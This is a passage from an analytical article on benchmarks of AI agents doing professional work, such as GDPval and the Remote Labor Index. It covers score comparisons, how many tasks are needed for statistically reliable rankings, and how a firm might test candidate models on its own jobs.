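| *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, 2026 | Programs | GLM-5.2 (17.9), Qwen3.7-Plus (17.5), Kimi K2.6 (17.0) |

The top model on GDPval has changed repeatedly. In the first results, in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning or tying against the human expert 74% of the time, and the ordinary GPT-5.2 was doing so 71% of the time. They won outright 60% and 50% of the time, respectively, so the gap between them is three points if ties count and ten if they don't.

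Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the public tasks, in which a model compares work produced by two models. In June, it gave Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890, just ahead of GPT-5.5 in the ranking. Because the comparisons include no human work, they can rank the models but can't show whether either is as good as a professional.

On the Remote Labor Index, the percentages correspond to 38 accepted projects for Fable 5, 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in July, so the published figure has changed slightly.) The first results, in 2025, were even lower, with each model completing two to six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Ranking by value therefore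 put Sonnet ahead, but direct comparisons of all their work put Grok ahead.

GPT-5.5 is last of three on the Remote Labor Index and first on *Agents' Last Exam*, but the evidence for this apparent reversal is uneven. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects is unlikely to be luck. On *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by two points, or about three tasks out of roughly 150, so the true order could easily be the other way round. Its eight-point lead over Opus 4.8 is about 1.8 standard errors.

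Several things could explain a real difference between the two sets of tasks. The freelance projects depend more on how things look. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the other two models. In *Agents' Last Exam*, both Claude models ran in Claude Code, which may have held them back, since the older Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code but 20.4% in Cursor, another harness. Running all three models with the same budget on both sets of tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the work itself.

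*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* can't help decide this, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test any model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Among the models they did test, GLM-5.2 has the highest unweighted average, but its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus is only 0.4 points over 100 tasks, far too small to rank the two. Qwen3.7-Plus leads by 106.5 to 93.5 when tasks are weighted by their estimated market price, and it also leads when they are weighted by the time a person needs. The prices reflect junior office work in China, at about $3 an hour, so a firm elsewhere might weight the same tasks differently.

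The tests also differ on whether jobs that take people longer are harder for models. On *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, models do worse on longer jobs. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects, where a model may finish a long coding job in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A buyer therefore can't assume a model will do a job well just because a person could do it quickly.

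### Missing context and hidden tasks

One objection to these tests is that they are too tidy. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets only the files it needs, it can't ask questions, and the request doesn't change halfway through. These conditions are fairly realistic for a freelancer but not for an employee.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests whether a model can find the right material, a skill that FinQA leaves out. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which are set in 33 simulated workplaces where the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. But Brand and Burnham note that about 90% of the tasks need only a written response, and that the model still gets a single set of instructions. None of these tests will show whether one model is much better than another at asking for missing information.

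Giving models web access makes a test more realistic, but it can also let them look up answers they are meant to work out. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. A model asked to forecast the energy market in early 2025 may now be able to find out what happened.

Test makers also have to decide how much to publish. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tasks or confirming the grading. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* publishes everything, including the checking programs, so anyone can inspect it and developers can train on it. Sun and colleagues compromise by publishing about a tenth of their tasks and planning to replace them over time. Their main results come from the public tasks, however, so protection against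 later models being trained on the test will depend on how often they replace those tasks.

### How many tasks are enough

Long tasks take a lot of work to write and grade, so these tests have few of them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, has 46, so each task is worth more than two percentage points.

Suppose one model would pass 65% of a very large set of jobs and another 60%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each model does a separate random sample, the number of tasks needed per model is

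n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 tasks per model. Even all of GDPval's 1,320 tasks would fall short. With Claw-Eval-Live's 105, the same calculation can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points, and its first and last models are 23 points apart.

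Giving both models the same tasks usually helps a good deal. Tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which model is better, so they add no noise to the comparison. What matters is d, the share of tasks that exactly one of the two passes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Tasks that only one model passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 47% | 1,470 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

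The first row shows what to expect if the two models' results on each task are independent. In practice, some tasks are hard for nearly every model. On Claw-Eval-Live, all 13 models passed the same 19 tasks and failed the same 27, so any two of them can differ on at most the remaining 59.

Some of the difference between models' results on a single run is luck. Two identical models that each have a 50% chance of passing a task will get different results half the time. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces the effect of luck, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

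The calculations also assume that tasks are independent. APEX-Agents has about 14.5 tasks per simulated workplace. If differences between two models on tasks from the same workplace had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed figure), the 480 tasks would provide as much information as about 200 independent ones.

Comparing models on partial scores takes fewer tasks. If the difference between two models' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 25 points, again an assumption, detecting a five-point gap in averages takes about 7.85 × 25² / 5², or 196 tasks. This is a good reason to record partial credit, but only if the user cares about partial progress, because otherwise a precise average can still put the wrong model first.

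### Cheap tests first, then the user's own work

A buyer needs to make a good choice at a reasonable cost, which doesn't require proving that one model is better. A practical way is to shorten the list with cheap subtask tests and then have the remaining models do a sample of the buyer's own work.

In the first stage, a bank with 30 candidate models can drop those far behind on a broad average. It can also run a few quick tests, in its own harness, of skills it knows it needs. Cheap tests made from generated requests for particular occupations could be useful too. The bank should also drop any model it can't use for legal or technical reasons, whatever its score.

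The cutoff should be generous, because a strict one would have removed Qwen3-Next in MCPGen despite its good results on whole workflows. Keeping one cheap or specialised model from further down the list slightly reduces the risk of losing a model like this.

Suppose four models remain. The bank draws 60 past jobs at random, with more from the kinds of work that matter most to it. Each model gets the same files, tools and spending limit it would have in daily use. Senior analysts review the results without seeing the models' names. For each result, they record whether they would accept it, how many minutes of repair it needs, or whether someone would have to start again. Hong and colleagues did something similar at Epoch AI when they judged models by the standards they apply to staff.

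Grading 240 products at 20 minutes each would take 80 hours. The bank could reduce that time by letting a model reject files that don't open or clearly don't meet the request, as long as analysts check a sample of the rejections.

Sixty jobs are far too few to confirm a five-point difference between two models, but they can still help someone choose between them. Suppose the models get different verdicts on 30% of jobs and one is truly 10 points better. The better model would score higher about 92% of the time. If it is only five points better, it would score higher about 76% of the time, but a wrong choice would matter less.

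Subtasks become useful again once the bank knows which jobs its chosen model gets wrong. If the valuations are often wrong, an analyst can give the model the right page and ask only for the figures. If the figures are correct, the analyst can check whether the model chooses a sensible growth rate from a short description of the company. If it does, the fault is probably in finding the pages or building the spreadsheet. A template might fix a badly built spreadsheet, while a person may have to keep choosing the growth rate. The bank can then rerun the failed jobs with some new ones to see whether the change also helps on jobs that didn't prompt it.
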